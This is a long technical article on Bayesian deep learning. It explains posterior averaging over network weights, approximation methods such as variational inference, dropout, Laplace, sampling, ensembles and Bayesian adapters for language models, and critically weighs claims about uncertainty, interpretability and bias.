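# Bayesian Deep Learning as a Route to Model Uncertainty, Interpretability and Less Biased Predictions

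## What a Bayesian neural network is and what is claimed for it

Bayesian deep learning combines neural networks with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters, whereas ordinary training gives each parameter a single fixed value. Each prediction is an average over that distribution. The idea dates from the early 1990s. Its advocates say that it gives reliable confidence estimates, makes predictions easier to explain, and offers a way to find and reduce bias.

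### Weights and ordinary training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. For example, a network might take a medical scan as input and output the probability that a lesion on it is benign. It passes the pixel values through layers of multiplications, sums and simple non-linear steps. The result depends on the weights, so different weights can give a different probability for the same scan.

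To train the network, engineers collect scans with known answers and choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, until further steps barely reduce it. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answers, often with a penalty on large weights. Minimising this loss means searching for the single most probable setting of the weights, as Wilson explains in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019).

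A modern network has so many weights that very different settings of them usually fit the training scans about equally well. Ordinary training keeps whichever setting it happens to reach, even though the others can lead to conflicting predictions on a scan unlike any in the training set.

### Bayes' rule and the model average

Bayes' rule offers a way to keep the others in play. Write w for one complete setting of the weights and D for the training data. Then

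p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

Here p(w) is the prior, the probability the modeller gives each setting of the weights before taking the data into account. The likelihood, p(D | w), is how probable the observed answers would be if w were the right setting. Dividing by p(D), the likelihood averaged over the prior, makes the results add up to one. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data.

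Consider a toy case with only three candidate networks, A, B and C, each with a prior probability of one third. Their likelihoods are in the ratio 5:3:2. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probabilities are proportional to the likelihoods, which gives 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

Now a new scan arrives. A gives a probability of 0.95 that the lesion is benign, B gives 0.90, and C gives 0.10. An engineer who kept only the best network would report 0.95. The Bayesian answer weights each output by the posterior probability of the network that produced it:

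0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.475 + 0.270 + 0.020 = 0.765

Almost all of the drop comes from C, which has a one-in-five chance of being the right network and whose output points the other way. This figure of 0.765 is a Bayesian model average. The settings of a real network form a continuum, so the sum becomes an integral, with x for the new input and y for a possible answer:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

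Wilson argues that this averaging, more than the prior or Bayes' rule, makes a method Bayesian. On this view, ordinary training is a crude approximation that puts all of the posterior probability on one setting of the weights. The approximation does little harm if the posterior is sharply peaked. It should be worst for large networks, because the data leave many settings plausible and those settings make meaningfully different predictions. Averaging also assumes that exactly one setting is right and that the data have not yet shown which. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a single setting, so if the truth is a combination of several, the average can get worse.

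Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so approximate inference is used instead, usually by averaging the outputs of a manageable number of weight settings. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, gives the intuition that a prediction is probably unreliable if perturbing the weights produces conflicting outputs for the same input, and probably sound if the outputs hold steady under sizeable perturbations.

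The spread in the outputs is therefore what counts, and the spread in the weights is a poor guide to it. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) studied graph neural networks (networks for data made up of linked nodes) with a Bayesian output layer. It found that with more training data, the predictions became more accurate and less uncertain, while the posterior over the weights grew wider.

### Two reasons to be unsure

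The toy average is as low as 0.765 because the candidates' predictions differ. If A, B and C had each given 0.765, the average would be the same, but the scan would be ambiguous under every candidate, and finding out which one is right would not make the prediction more certain.

Conflict among the candidates is a sign of model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data or a better model could reduce. Ambiguity that all the candidates share is data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates data uncertainty with cars approaching a fork in the road. About half the drivers in the middle lane go left and half go right, and more recordings would not make it possible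 to tell which way the next driver will turn. Uncertainty about how to steer on a road that never appears in the recordings is model uncertainty, and data from driving there would reduce it.

The division between data uncertainty and model uncertainty depends on what the model observes. Henning gives the example of a coin flip. If nobody measures the throw, the best possible forecast is 50/50 and the uncertainty lies in the data. If the throw is measured, mechanics determines how the coin lands, so any remaining uncertainty comes from not having learned the mechanics. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data, in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

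### Where the claims come from

The survey credits the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to MacKay and Neal. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) put error bars on a network's weights and outputs, and derived a score that automatically penalises models more complex than the data warrant. MacKay also claimed that the approach "helps detect poor underlying assumptions in learning models".

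Two years later, in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1994) identified two difficulties. The first is that a prior over weights "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge", since people have beliefs about things like lesions but not about individual weights in a network. The second is that averaging over the posterior takes a great deal of computation. Neal proposed a class of priors that behave sensibly as the network grows without limit, and a simulation method for drawing weight settings from the posterior. With these, large networks gave good results even on small data sets. The method was also effective at determining which inputs were relevant to the prediction, an early form of the claim about interpretability.

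The broader claims for Bayesian neural networks came with modern deep learning. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argued for them using the example of self-driving cars. Such a car's software is typically a pipeline in which one component perceives the scene, the next predicts how other road users will move, and the last decides what to do. In the first fatal crash of an assisted-driving system, the perception component mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and the error passed directly to the motion planner.

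McAllister and colleagues describe a crossing where an oncoming car is about to turn across the path of an automated car, whose perception component misses the flashing indicator. If that component outputs only "no indicator", the later stages cannot predict the turn. If it outputs probabilities, the prediction stage can calculate the chance of an obstruction, and the decision stage can react in time. This thought experiment assumes the point in question, that a network which misses an indicator will also assign some probability to having missed it.

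The paper has three themes: safety, interpretability and compliance. Its safety argument depends on Bayesian methods throughout. Most of its interpretability proposals are not specific to Bayesian methods, such as plain-language answers to a passenger's questions, maps of the image regions that influenced a decision, and readable outputs from the intermediate stages. The specifically Bayesian proposals are to display the model's uncertainty as a heat map and to perturb an input and observe how that uncertainty changes. Compliance means following the passenger's wishes and the law. This requires learning preferences from very few examples and building logical rules into a network, for which the paper mainly proposes non-Bayesian techniques.

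*Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) extended the case to large-scale AI as a whole. This position paper, with 25 authors from across the field, opens with an exchange from January 2024. The researchers gave two chatbots a molecule in a standard text notation and asked whether its name was osmium tetroxide. The molecule was sulfuric acid, but Bing Chat confirmed the wrong name with 100% confidence and Llama-2-70B with 90%. Both systems are long out of date, and the example is better evidence of overconfidence than of a Bayesian remedy, since it includes no Bayesian chatbot for comparison.

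According to the position paper, a Bayesian model can signal low confidence when an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar, so that a system can defer to a human expert. The paper predicts that this will also reduce the risk from language models that are confidently wrong, and suggests that it could help with hallucinations and adversarial attacks.

On interpretability, Papamarkou and colleagues say that the posterior gives a probabilistic understanding of a network's parameters, and that averaging over different model structures leads to "more reliable and interpretable predictions". They concede that interpreting parameters "may seem less crucial" when networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have far more weights than the data can determine and serve only to approximate some unknown function. This concession weakens the claim considerably. In a regression with five coefficients, a posterior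 over the coefficient for age describes how age relates to the outcome. But a single weight among billions usually has no meaning that anyone could put into words, and a distribution over its values does not supply one. Papamarkou and colleagues call for research on the problem, especially for scientific uses. They give bias much less attention, listing fairness among the properties that a well-chosen prior might favour.

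Papers also tend to treat these claims as one. Di Sipio (2025), in *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, adapted BERT, a small, older language model, to multiple-choice questions using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Di Sipio placed an approximate posterior over the final classification layer and let the model abstain when its confidence was low. According to the paper, abstaining improves interpretability and contributes to ethical deployment. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right, improved modestly. In a smaller trial on thirty home-made questions, one answer was wrong despite high confidence. An abstention is useful information, but it hardly counts as an explanation because it gives no reason for the model's doubt.

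Even advocates are disappointed with progress so far. Papamarkou and colleagues describe adoption as sluggish and say the main obstacles are choosing a prior and computing the posterior, the same two Neal named thirty years earlier. Miani writes that at scale the field "over-promises but under-delivers" because rich distributions over weights require too much computation, and very simple ones have little or no advantage over an ordinary network.

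### The argument in four premises

The case for all three benefits has the same structure. It needs four things to be true together:

1. The prior and the family of models are adequate to the problem.
2. Approximate inference keeps the part of the posterior's spread that matters.
3. That spread carries information about errors, about reasons or about bias.
4. Someone, or some procedure, acts on it correctly.

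The averaging formula follows from the rules of probability and is not in dispute, but that does not guarantee a benefit. The three toy networks are enough to show where averaging can go wrong.

The prediction also depends on the prior. If the likelihoods stay the same but A and B each get a prior of 0.2 and C gets 0.6, the posterior becomes roughly 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43. The average for the same scan then falls from 0.765 to 0.575, even though the patient and the training data have not changed. The problem is worse if the right network is not among the candidates, because no weighting of A, B and C will recover it.

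Now suppose the prior is fine but the approximation finds A and B and misses C. Their posterior weights rescale to 0.625 and 0.375, and the average is 0.93, close to the single best network's prediction. This could happen in practice. McAllister and colleagues warned that existing approximations can underestimate the variance because they treat too many quantities as independent, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations that need little computation often differ substantially from the best reference posteriors available.

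Even an exact posterior shows only that C conflicts with A and B on this scan. C may be wrong, or it may be responding to a real sign of malignancy while A and B rely on a mark left by the scanner. The average is 0.765 in both cases. To show that such conflicts go with errors, researchers have to compare the predictions with known answers over many scans. To show that the conflicts reveal a reason or a bias, they also have to find out what each network responds to. The third premise could therefore hold for errors but fail for explanation and bias.

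Henning points out that making a prediction is different from deciding what to do about it. The same modest chance of rain may justify moving a wedding indoors but not cancelling a stroll. If a hospital sends every scan with a figure below 0.9 to a radiologist, this patient gets a second look with the Bayesian average but not with the single network's 0.95. If the threshold is 0.7, or the radiologist has no time to look properly, the extra computation makes no difference to the patient.

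## How the distribution over weights is approximated

In the toy example, an engineer could list three candidate networks and weigh each one. A real network has infinitely many candidates, so every practical method replaces the posterior over them with a simpler approximation. What a method leaves out determines whether its approximation keeps the spread that matters.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

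The obstacle is p(D), the term that Bayes' rule divides by:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

This integral makes the exact posterior intractable, as *A deep learning approach to member identification and mass estimation* (2026) notes for a network that estimates the masses of galaxy clusters. The smallest network tested in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) has 2,701 weights. Brute force does not help, because trying every combination of just ten values per weight would take 10^2701 runs through the training data.

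In the special case where the output is linear in the weights and the prior and noise are both Gaussian, the posterior is also Gaussian and can be calculated exactly with algebra. The output of a deep network is not linear in its weights, and the posterior has curved ridges and many separate peaks.

Even a Gaussian is too big to store in full, because it needs a mean for every weight and a covariance for every pair of weights. For a network with a million weights, the covariances form a table of a trillion numbers, which takes up about four terabytes. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for physics simulations, gives the size of this table as a reason to approximate.

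### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into a search. The engineer picks a family of simple distributions q(w) and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over weights drawn from q. It contains the posterior that nobody can compute, but Bayes' rule allows a rearrangement:

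log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The left-hand side of the first line does not depend on q, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) brings q closer to the posterior even when p(D) is unknown. The ELBO's first term rewards weights that fit the data, and its second term penalises differences between q and the prior.

The usual choice for q is a mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and treats the weights as independent. Bayes by Backprop (2015) trains this distribution by drawing a standard normal number ε for every weight at each step, setting w = μ + σε, and running the network with those weights. Since w is a smooth function of μ and σ, the method can use ordinary backpropagation to adjust both in the direction that raises the ELBO.

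Gillis and Trappenberg say the approximation doubles the number of trainable parameters and adds considerable time in training and in use. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, averages each prediction over 100 draws of the weights. For its larger image task, it also centres the prior on already trained weights and starts q with a standard deviation of only 0.001. This is a sensible way to get a large network to train, but the prior no longer represents a belief held before seeing any images.

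IVON, a more recent method, makes mean-field inference nearly as cheap as ordinary training. It draws w from q, computes the gradient g of the average loss at that point, and uses g × (w − μ)/σ² as a rough estimate of how sharply the loss curves along each weight. A running average h of these estimates then sets the width of q:

σ² = 1 / (N(h + δ))

N is the number of training examples, and δ comes from the prior. Weights that the data determine precisely get a small σ. h also scales the updates to the means. Adam, the standard training algorithm, already stores one such scaling number per weight, so IVON needs hardly any extra memory.

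Treating the weights as independent can make the approximation much too confident. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights closely but leave their difference almost free, so that the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 along the direction in which both weights rise together and 1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The best mean-field Gaussian gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.14. Now take a new input, of a kind the training data did not cover, whose output is the difference between the two weights. The true standard deviation of that output is 1.41, but the mean-field approximation gives 0.20, which is too small by a factor of seven.

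### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a network at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times, and treating the spread of the outputs as a measure of its uncertainty.

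Their justification is variational. If M is a layer's trained weight matrix and each zᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, then a pass with dropout uses the random weights

W = M × diag(z₁, …, z_k)

Dropout defines a distribution q over weights, and training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximately maximises an evidence lower bound (ELBO) for q. The method adds no parameters, and a prediction requires one forward pass per sample of the weights, perhaps 50 in all.

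Dropout gives q an unusual form, in which every sample is the same trained network with some units dropped. The engineer chooses the dropout rate p, usually to improve accuracy, and p largely determines how much the samples differ. A real posterior narrows as data accumulate, but with a fixed dropout rate the samples need not agree more after ten times as much data.

### The Laplace approximation

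The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. If ŵ is the trained setting, the log posterior is near a peak there, so its slope is close to zero and its shape depends mainly on its curvature. Keeping only the curvature gives a Gaussian:

q(w) = N(ŵ, Σ), with Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss summed over the examples, and σ₀² is the prior variance. The variance is small where the loss rises steeply, because the data closely determine the weights there, and it equals the prior variance where the loss is flat.

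At the point where training stops, the loss may still curve downwards in some directions, in which case H would imply a negative variance. The standard fix is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, whose curvature is never negative. Building it requires the Jacobian J(x), a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The full matrix is too large, so it is also standard to keep only its diagonal, a compact approximation for each layer, or the part for the last layer.

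Sampling from this Gaussian often gives poor predictions. The true posterior may follow a narrow curved valley, while the Gaussian extends in straight lines, so many samples land on the valley's walls, where the network fits badly. Linearised Laplace avoids this by replacing the network with its straight-line approximation around ŵ:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

If the network is replaced by a linear approximation in its weights around their trained values, the average prediction equals that of the trained network. The variance has the closed form J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the weights and Σ is the covariance of the weights. There is a good reason to use this approximation, because the Gauss–Newton matrix is exactly the curvature of the linearized network, so using the matrix already implies the approximation. Since the average prediction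 is unchanged, it keeps the trained network's accuracy but cannot correct its mistakes.

### Sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo approximates the posterior without assuming a particular shape for it. The method moves randomly through weight space, and in the long run the fraction of steps that land in each region matches that region's posterior probability.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Neal applied to neural networks, treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape of height U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w). Good settings lie low. Each round has these steps:

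1. Give the ball a random momentum r.
2. Follow the laws of motion for a number of small steps, using the slope of U each time.
3. Compute the total energy, U(w) + |r|²/2, at the start and at the end.
4. Accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)), and otherwise stay put.

The last step corrects for errors in the simulated motion and makes the samples exact in the limit. But each small step of the simulation requires computing the slope over the whole training set. Drawing a thousand samples at a hundred steps each takes 100,000 passes through the data, while ordinary training might take a hundred. Researchers therefore use the method mostly to produce a reference posterior for checking methods that need less computation.

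Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is the budget version. It estimates the slope from a small batch of examples and adds noise of a prescribed size:

w ← w + (ε/2) × (estimated slope of the log posterior) + √ε × (standard normal noise)

Each step takes about as much computation as a normal training step. But without the accept-or-reject test, the samples are exact only as the step size ε shrinks to zero, and small steps explore slowly. Both methods must store every set of weights they will later average.

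### Deep ensembles, and whether they are Bayesian

A deep ensemble needs no new mathematics. The engineer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and averages the predictions. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and running time of one. Miani considers this unrealistic for models with billions of weights.

Researchers have long disputed whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian. One argument against it uses linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The loss has a single minimum, so every ensemble member ends up there and the spread is zero, however little data there is, but the posterior for the same problem is wide. *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) points out that something similar could happen in a deep network, because all members minimise the same objective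 and a good enough optimiser can drive them together. Miani adds that the variety among members depends on things like the choice of optimiser and its settings, which do not appear in Bayes' rule, and that variety seems harder to get in larger networks.

An ensemble also gives its members equal weight. One made of networks A, B and C from the toy example would give 0.65, whereas the Bayesian average is 0.765.

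An ensemble averages over several good explanations of the data, which Wilson regards as the essence of the Bayesian approach. If we can evaluate the integral at only five weight settings, we should choose ones that make different predictions, because five draws from around one solution may be faithful samples of that neighbourhood and still give nearly the same answer. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly rate full ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates.

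A change to the training procedure can also bring ensembles closer to the posterior. For each member, weights w₀ are drawn from the prior and fresh noise is added to the training targets. Training then penalises the member's distance from w₀ instead of from zero. In the linear Gaussian case, this makes each trained member an exact draw from the posterior. Ensembles anchored to the prior build on this idea, but the guarantee does not carry over to deep networks.

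Whether an ordinary ensemble is called Bayesian matters less than what one can infer from the spread of its predictions. The ensemble is a reasonable, and often very good, approximation to the averaged prediction, but its members are not samples from the posterior, so no theorem guarantees that their spread is the right size.

### One region, and one choice of coordinates

The Laplace approximation covers only the neighbourhood of ŵ, and dropout samples are all parts of one network. Mean-field inference could in principle use a q wide enough to span several peaks, but the KL divergence penalises this. If a posterior has two equal peaks of width 1, at −10 and +10, a Gaussian that matches only one of them has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.7. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both has a divergence of about 18, because most of its mass falls in the empty space between them. Minimising the divergence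 therefore favours a q that misses half of the posterior. Sampling methods can in theory move between peaks, but a chain may take impractically long to do so.

An approximation can miss a peak without harm if it covers another that represents the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so a layer with 50 hidden units has 50! (about 3 × 10⁶⁴) equivalent copies of every solution, and the approximation needs only one. Missing a region like network C's is harmful because its predictions differ. Hybrids such as MultiSWAG try to capture the spread both within and between regions by fitting a Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks.

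Another weakness of fitting a Gaussian to the weights is that the estimated uncertainty depends on which weights the network uses to express its function. For example, a tiny network with weights a and b and output a × b × x computes the same function at a = 1, b = 1 as at a = 10, b = 0.1, and training without a penalty on the weights could stop at either. With one noisy observation at x = 1, a noise variance of 10 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight, linearised Laplace gives the output at x = 1 a variance of 1.67 around the first setting and 9.09, more than five times as much, around the second.

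The exact posterior does not have this problem, since it covers both settings at once and a change of coordinates transforms the prior too. Miani reports that the dependence on coordinates can make Laplace unstable in practice, and shows that variational inference has a related problem. In a one-dimensional example with one high peak and several lower ones, Miani repeated a search from the same starting point, changing only the number used to describe the width of q. The search reached the highest peak when that number was the variance, but got stuck on a lower one when it was the logarithm or the inverse of the variance.

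### Large language models: a posterior over the adapter only

None of these methods is comfortable with billions of weights. The common way out for language models is to leave almost all of the weights alone. A low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix W₀ of size m × n by adding a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA, where B is m × r and A is r × n

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Four methods place a posterior over the adapter, and they differ mainly in how many quantities they treat as random.

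Laplace-LoRA trains the adapter normally and then applies the Laplace approximation to it. With θ for all the adapter's weights and θ̂ for their trained values,

q(θ) = N(θ̂, (G + λI)⁻¹)

G is the Gauss–Newton matrix for the adapter alone, and λ is the prior precision, the inverse of the prior's variance. According to Edeling and Coveney, the method sets λ by maximising the Laplace estimate of p(D), to try to correct the overconfidence that fine-tuning can cause. G is still large, so the method stores it in factored form.

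BLoB learns the spread during fine-tuning. It makes only A random, with Aᵢⱼ ~ N(Mᵢⱼ, Ωᵢⱼ²), and trains M, Ω and B together by maximising an ELBO, much as Bayes by Backprop does. The full matrix then has mean W₀ + BM, and the covariance of its j-th column is

B × diag(Ω₁ⱼ², …, Ωᵣⱼ²) × Bᵀ

So independent noise in A becomes correlated noise in W, at the cost of one extra number for each entry of A.

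ScalaBL goes further and puts only r random numbers in each adapted matrix:

W = W₀ + B × diag(s) × A, with s ~ N(μ, diag(σ²))

A and B act as fixed maps that carry the randomness in s into the full matrix. This adds only about a thousand parameters to a whole language model.

Training-Free Bayesianization works on a finished adapter and needs no gradients. It factors B into U × diag(d) × Vᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one, and rewrites the adapter as (U diag(d))(VᵀA). It then adds noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ to row i of the second factor. The dᵢ cancel, so the noise that reaches W is equally large in every direction the adapter can use. Only σ is left to choose, and the method searches for the largest value that keeps performance on a small reference set within a chosen tolerance.

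All four leave the pre-trained weights W₀ fixed. They can represent uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning, but every sample shares what it learned in pre-training. If the original model assigns high probability to a false claim about a drug interaction, and the fine-tuning data don't cover that interaction, nothing pushes the samples to differ on it.

### Miani's kernel posterior

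Miani's thesis takes a different route to large networks and keeps the whole weight space. A network with more weights than training constraints has many directions in which the weights can move without changing its outputs on the training data, at least to a first approximation. These directions form what mathematicians call the kernel of the training Jacobian. Miani's posterior varies only along them:

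q(w) = N(ŵ, (I − P)/α)

P is the projection onto the directions that do affect the training outputs, so I − P keeps the rest, and α is the prior precision. The formula assumes that the trained network fits the data perfectly. For a new input, the variance is the part of its Jacobian that the training data leave free:

variance(x) = trace( J(x)(I − P)J(x)ᵀ ) / α

One of Miani's illustrations fits a straight line, w₁x + w₂, to a single data point, y = 1 at x = 1/3. Every line through that point satisfies w₁ + 3w₂ = 3, so the weights can move freely in the direction (3, −1). With α = 1, the variance formula gives (3x − 1)²/10. As one would hope, the variance is 0 at the data point and grows away from it, to 0.1 at x = 0 and 2.5 at x = 2.

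P is hard to compute. For 50,000 training images and ten classes, the textbook formula requires inverting a matrix with 500,000 rows. Miani offers two ways to avoid this.

Alternating projections uses the fact that a direction in weight space leaves predictions unchanged on the whole training set only if it leaves them unchanged on every batch. The algorithm takes a random vector and removes the part that affects predictions on the first batch, then the part that affects the second, cycling through the batches until the vector hardly changes. Each removal needs only a small matrix. For a network with far more weights than training outputs, memory use grows only in proportion to the number of weights, and a fixed number of cycles takes about as long as the same number of passes of ordinary training.

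The other algorithm, Sketched Lanczos, computes the variance without drawing samples. It finds the directions that most affect the training outputs and immediately compresses each one with a random transformation that roughly preserves lengths, so it never has to hold the uncompressed directions in memory together.

Miani calls this an exact posterior, which is true under two assumptions that the thesis describes as extreme: the network is linear in its weights, and the training answers contain no noise. Under the second assumption, the model's predictions have no uncertainty on any training input, even one whose label two radiologists disagreed about. The boundary of the kernel is also somewhat arbitrary. In Miani's measurements on networks of up to 300,000 weights, the influence of successive directions fell exponentially, so someone has to decide how small an influence counts as zero.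 And since α multiplies every variance equally, the method can rank inputs by uncertainty, but the size of the error bars has to be set by other means.

### Edeling and Coveney's active subspace

Edeling and Coveney's preprint of October 2026 also restricts a Gaussian to a few directions around a trained network, but makes nearly the opposite choice. It keeps the directions in which the training loss curves most and discards the flat ones because there are so many of them. Each has little effect by itself, but together they can make the intervals far too wide when samples pass through the full network.

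The method starts from a posterior with an adjustable strength β:

q(w) ∝ exp(−β L(w)) p(w)

L is the average loss per training example. For a regression with N examples and noise variance σ², ordinary Bayesian updating corresponds to β = N/σ². Edeling and Coveney compare this with β = 1/σ², which gives the entire data set the weight of a single average example. The procedure then runs as follows:

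1. Find the d directions with the largest curvatures λ₁, …, λ_d. The Lanczos algorithm does this using only products of the curvature matrix with a vector, and so never builds the matrix.
2. Give direction j the variance 1/(βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²).
3. Choose the prior variance σ₀² by maximising an estimate of the evidence within those d directions.
4. Draw random shifts along the d directions, add them to the trained weights, and run the network.
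5. Increase d until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a held-out set of observations.

On a noisy one-dimensional curve, the weaker updating needed 2 directions with either 50 or 1,000 training points. The ordinary Bayesian version needed 31 directions with 50 points and 43 with 1,000, and its average prediction had visibly deteriorated with 1,000 points. On a concrete-strength data set, with a network of about a million weights, 3 directions were enough for the weaker version, while the ordinary one covered only about 60% of the observations with 50 directions.

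Edeling and Coveney argue that the weaker version of Bayesian updating suits this kind of low-dimensional approximation better. They do not conclude that ordinary updating is defective, since a posterior should narrow as data accumulate. However, much of the gap has a simpler explanation. Their intervals contain only the spread due to the weights, but the observations they have to cover also contain measurement noise.

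In the linearised version of the method, each direction adds at most 1/β to the variance of the prediction, averaged over the training inputs. Under ordinary updating, this limit is σ²/N. With σ = 0.1, 1,000 training points and 50 directions, the total is at most 0.0005, which gives an interval of about ±0.045. Even if the fitted curve were perfect, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would put roughly two-thirds of the observations outside that interval. Edeling and Coveney report about 40% coverage in this case, close to the one-third expected from a posterior that is working properly. Under the weaker updating, each direction can add up to σ², as much as the noise, so one or two directions can supply the missing variance. The standard remedy is to keep the ordinary posterior and add σ² to the variance of each prediction.

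The coverage figures also come from the held-out observations used to determine d, about a hundred in the concrete test. They show that the procedure can reach its target, but not how well the intervals would perform on new data.

The last test used a network with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. Without any perturbation, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid molecules. Ordinary updating barely changed that number, but the weaker version reduced it to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three. A few directions can therefore change what a generator produces, but a drop in valid output is not yet a measure of its uncertainty, and Edeling and Coveney call the test a sensitivity study. Highfield (2026), Coveney's co-author, also says in *How Science Works*, a sympathetic account, that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

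Discarding the flat directions also removes the differences between candidates that fit the training data equally well, and the prediction for an unfamiliar input may depend on those differences. In Miani's straight-line example, the data determine only the direction (1, 3). A posterior confined to that direction would give predictions with some spread at the data point but none at x = −3, far away from it.

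## Whether model uncertainty can be told apart from noise in the data

More training scans can reduce model uncertainty, but data uncertainty needs a different remedy, perhaps a biopsy. Most Bayesian methods and ensembles use the same formula to separate the two.

### The entropy split

The formula uses entropy. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

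It is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when both are equally likely. For a group of networks,

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the standard estimate of data uncertainty, because this much uncertainty would remain even if we knew which network was right. The disagreement is the standard estimate of model uncertainty. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network, or how much we should expect to learn about which network is right by seeing the correct answer. In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next, researchers call it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

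Here are three cases with two equally weighted networks, each giving the probability that a lesion is benign:

| Predictions | Total (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9, but the lesion is malignant | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in the first two cases, and the split correctly distinguishes networks that disagree from networks that agree the case is ambiguous. In the third case both networks are wrong in the same way, so their disagreement is zero and the formula attributes all the remaining uncertainty to noise. The formula uses only the predictions, so every number in that row would be the same if the lesion were benign. Ignorance that all the networks share therefore never appears as model uncertainty.

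Mutual information is also an odd measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes that it is not highest when ignorance is complete. If we know nothing about the right probability, so that the candidates' predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. That is about half of what two candidates predicting 0.9 and 0.1 produce.

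### Why the two estimates move together

In practice, estimates of model uncertainty and data uncertainty rank images in much the same order. If the two were separated as intended, an image could score high on one and low on the other. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large benchmark in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It also reports a correlation of 0.985 between them for a network that started from pre-trained weights, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

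Some of this connection is arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small ensemble of networks cannot produce every combination of model uncertainty and noise. Suppose two networks give one of two answers an average probability of 0.995. Their disagreement can make up at most 11% of the total uncertainty, which happens when one gives 1.00 and the other 0.99. Ten networks with the same average can reach 37%, with nine at 1.00 and one at 0.95. So when predictions are confident, a small ensemble has to attribute most of its uncertainty to noise, whatever the true cause.

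Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall into this range. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million weights and found that the share of total uncertainty due to disagreement between ensemble members fell to about 20% for the largest. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share again.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers another possible reason why wider networks disagree less. A wide network may behave like an average over many smaller networks inside it. Averages vary less than the things averaged, so two wide networks would disagree less than two narrow ones even if neither had learned more. Kirsch supports this explanation by recovering some of the lost disagreement after splitting large models into diverse sub-models.

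### Visible and invisible uncertainty in language models

To find out how much ignorance an ensemble misses, we need to measure the total ignorance. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) derives this measure from a language model's loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the next token, or piece of text. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable. This minimum is the loss floor, E, and any loss above it is reducible. For a well-calibrated model, the reducible loss equals the information about the next token in the context that the prediction fails to use.

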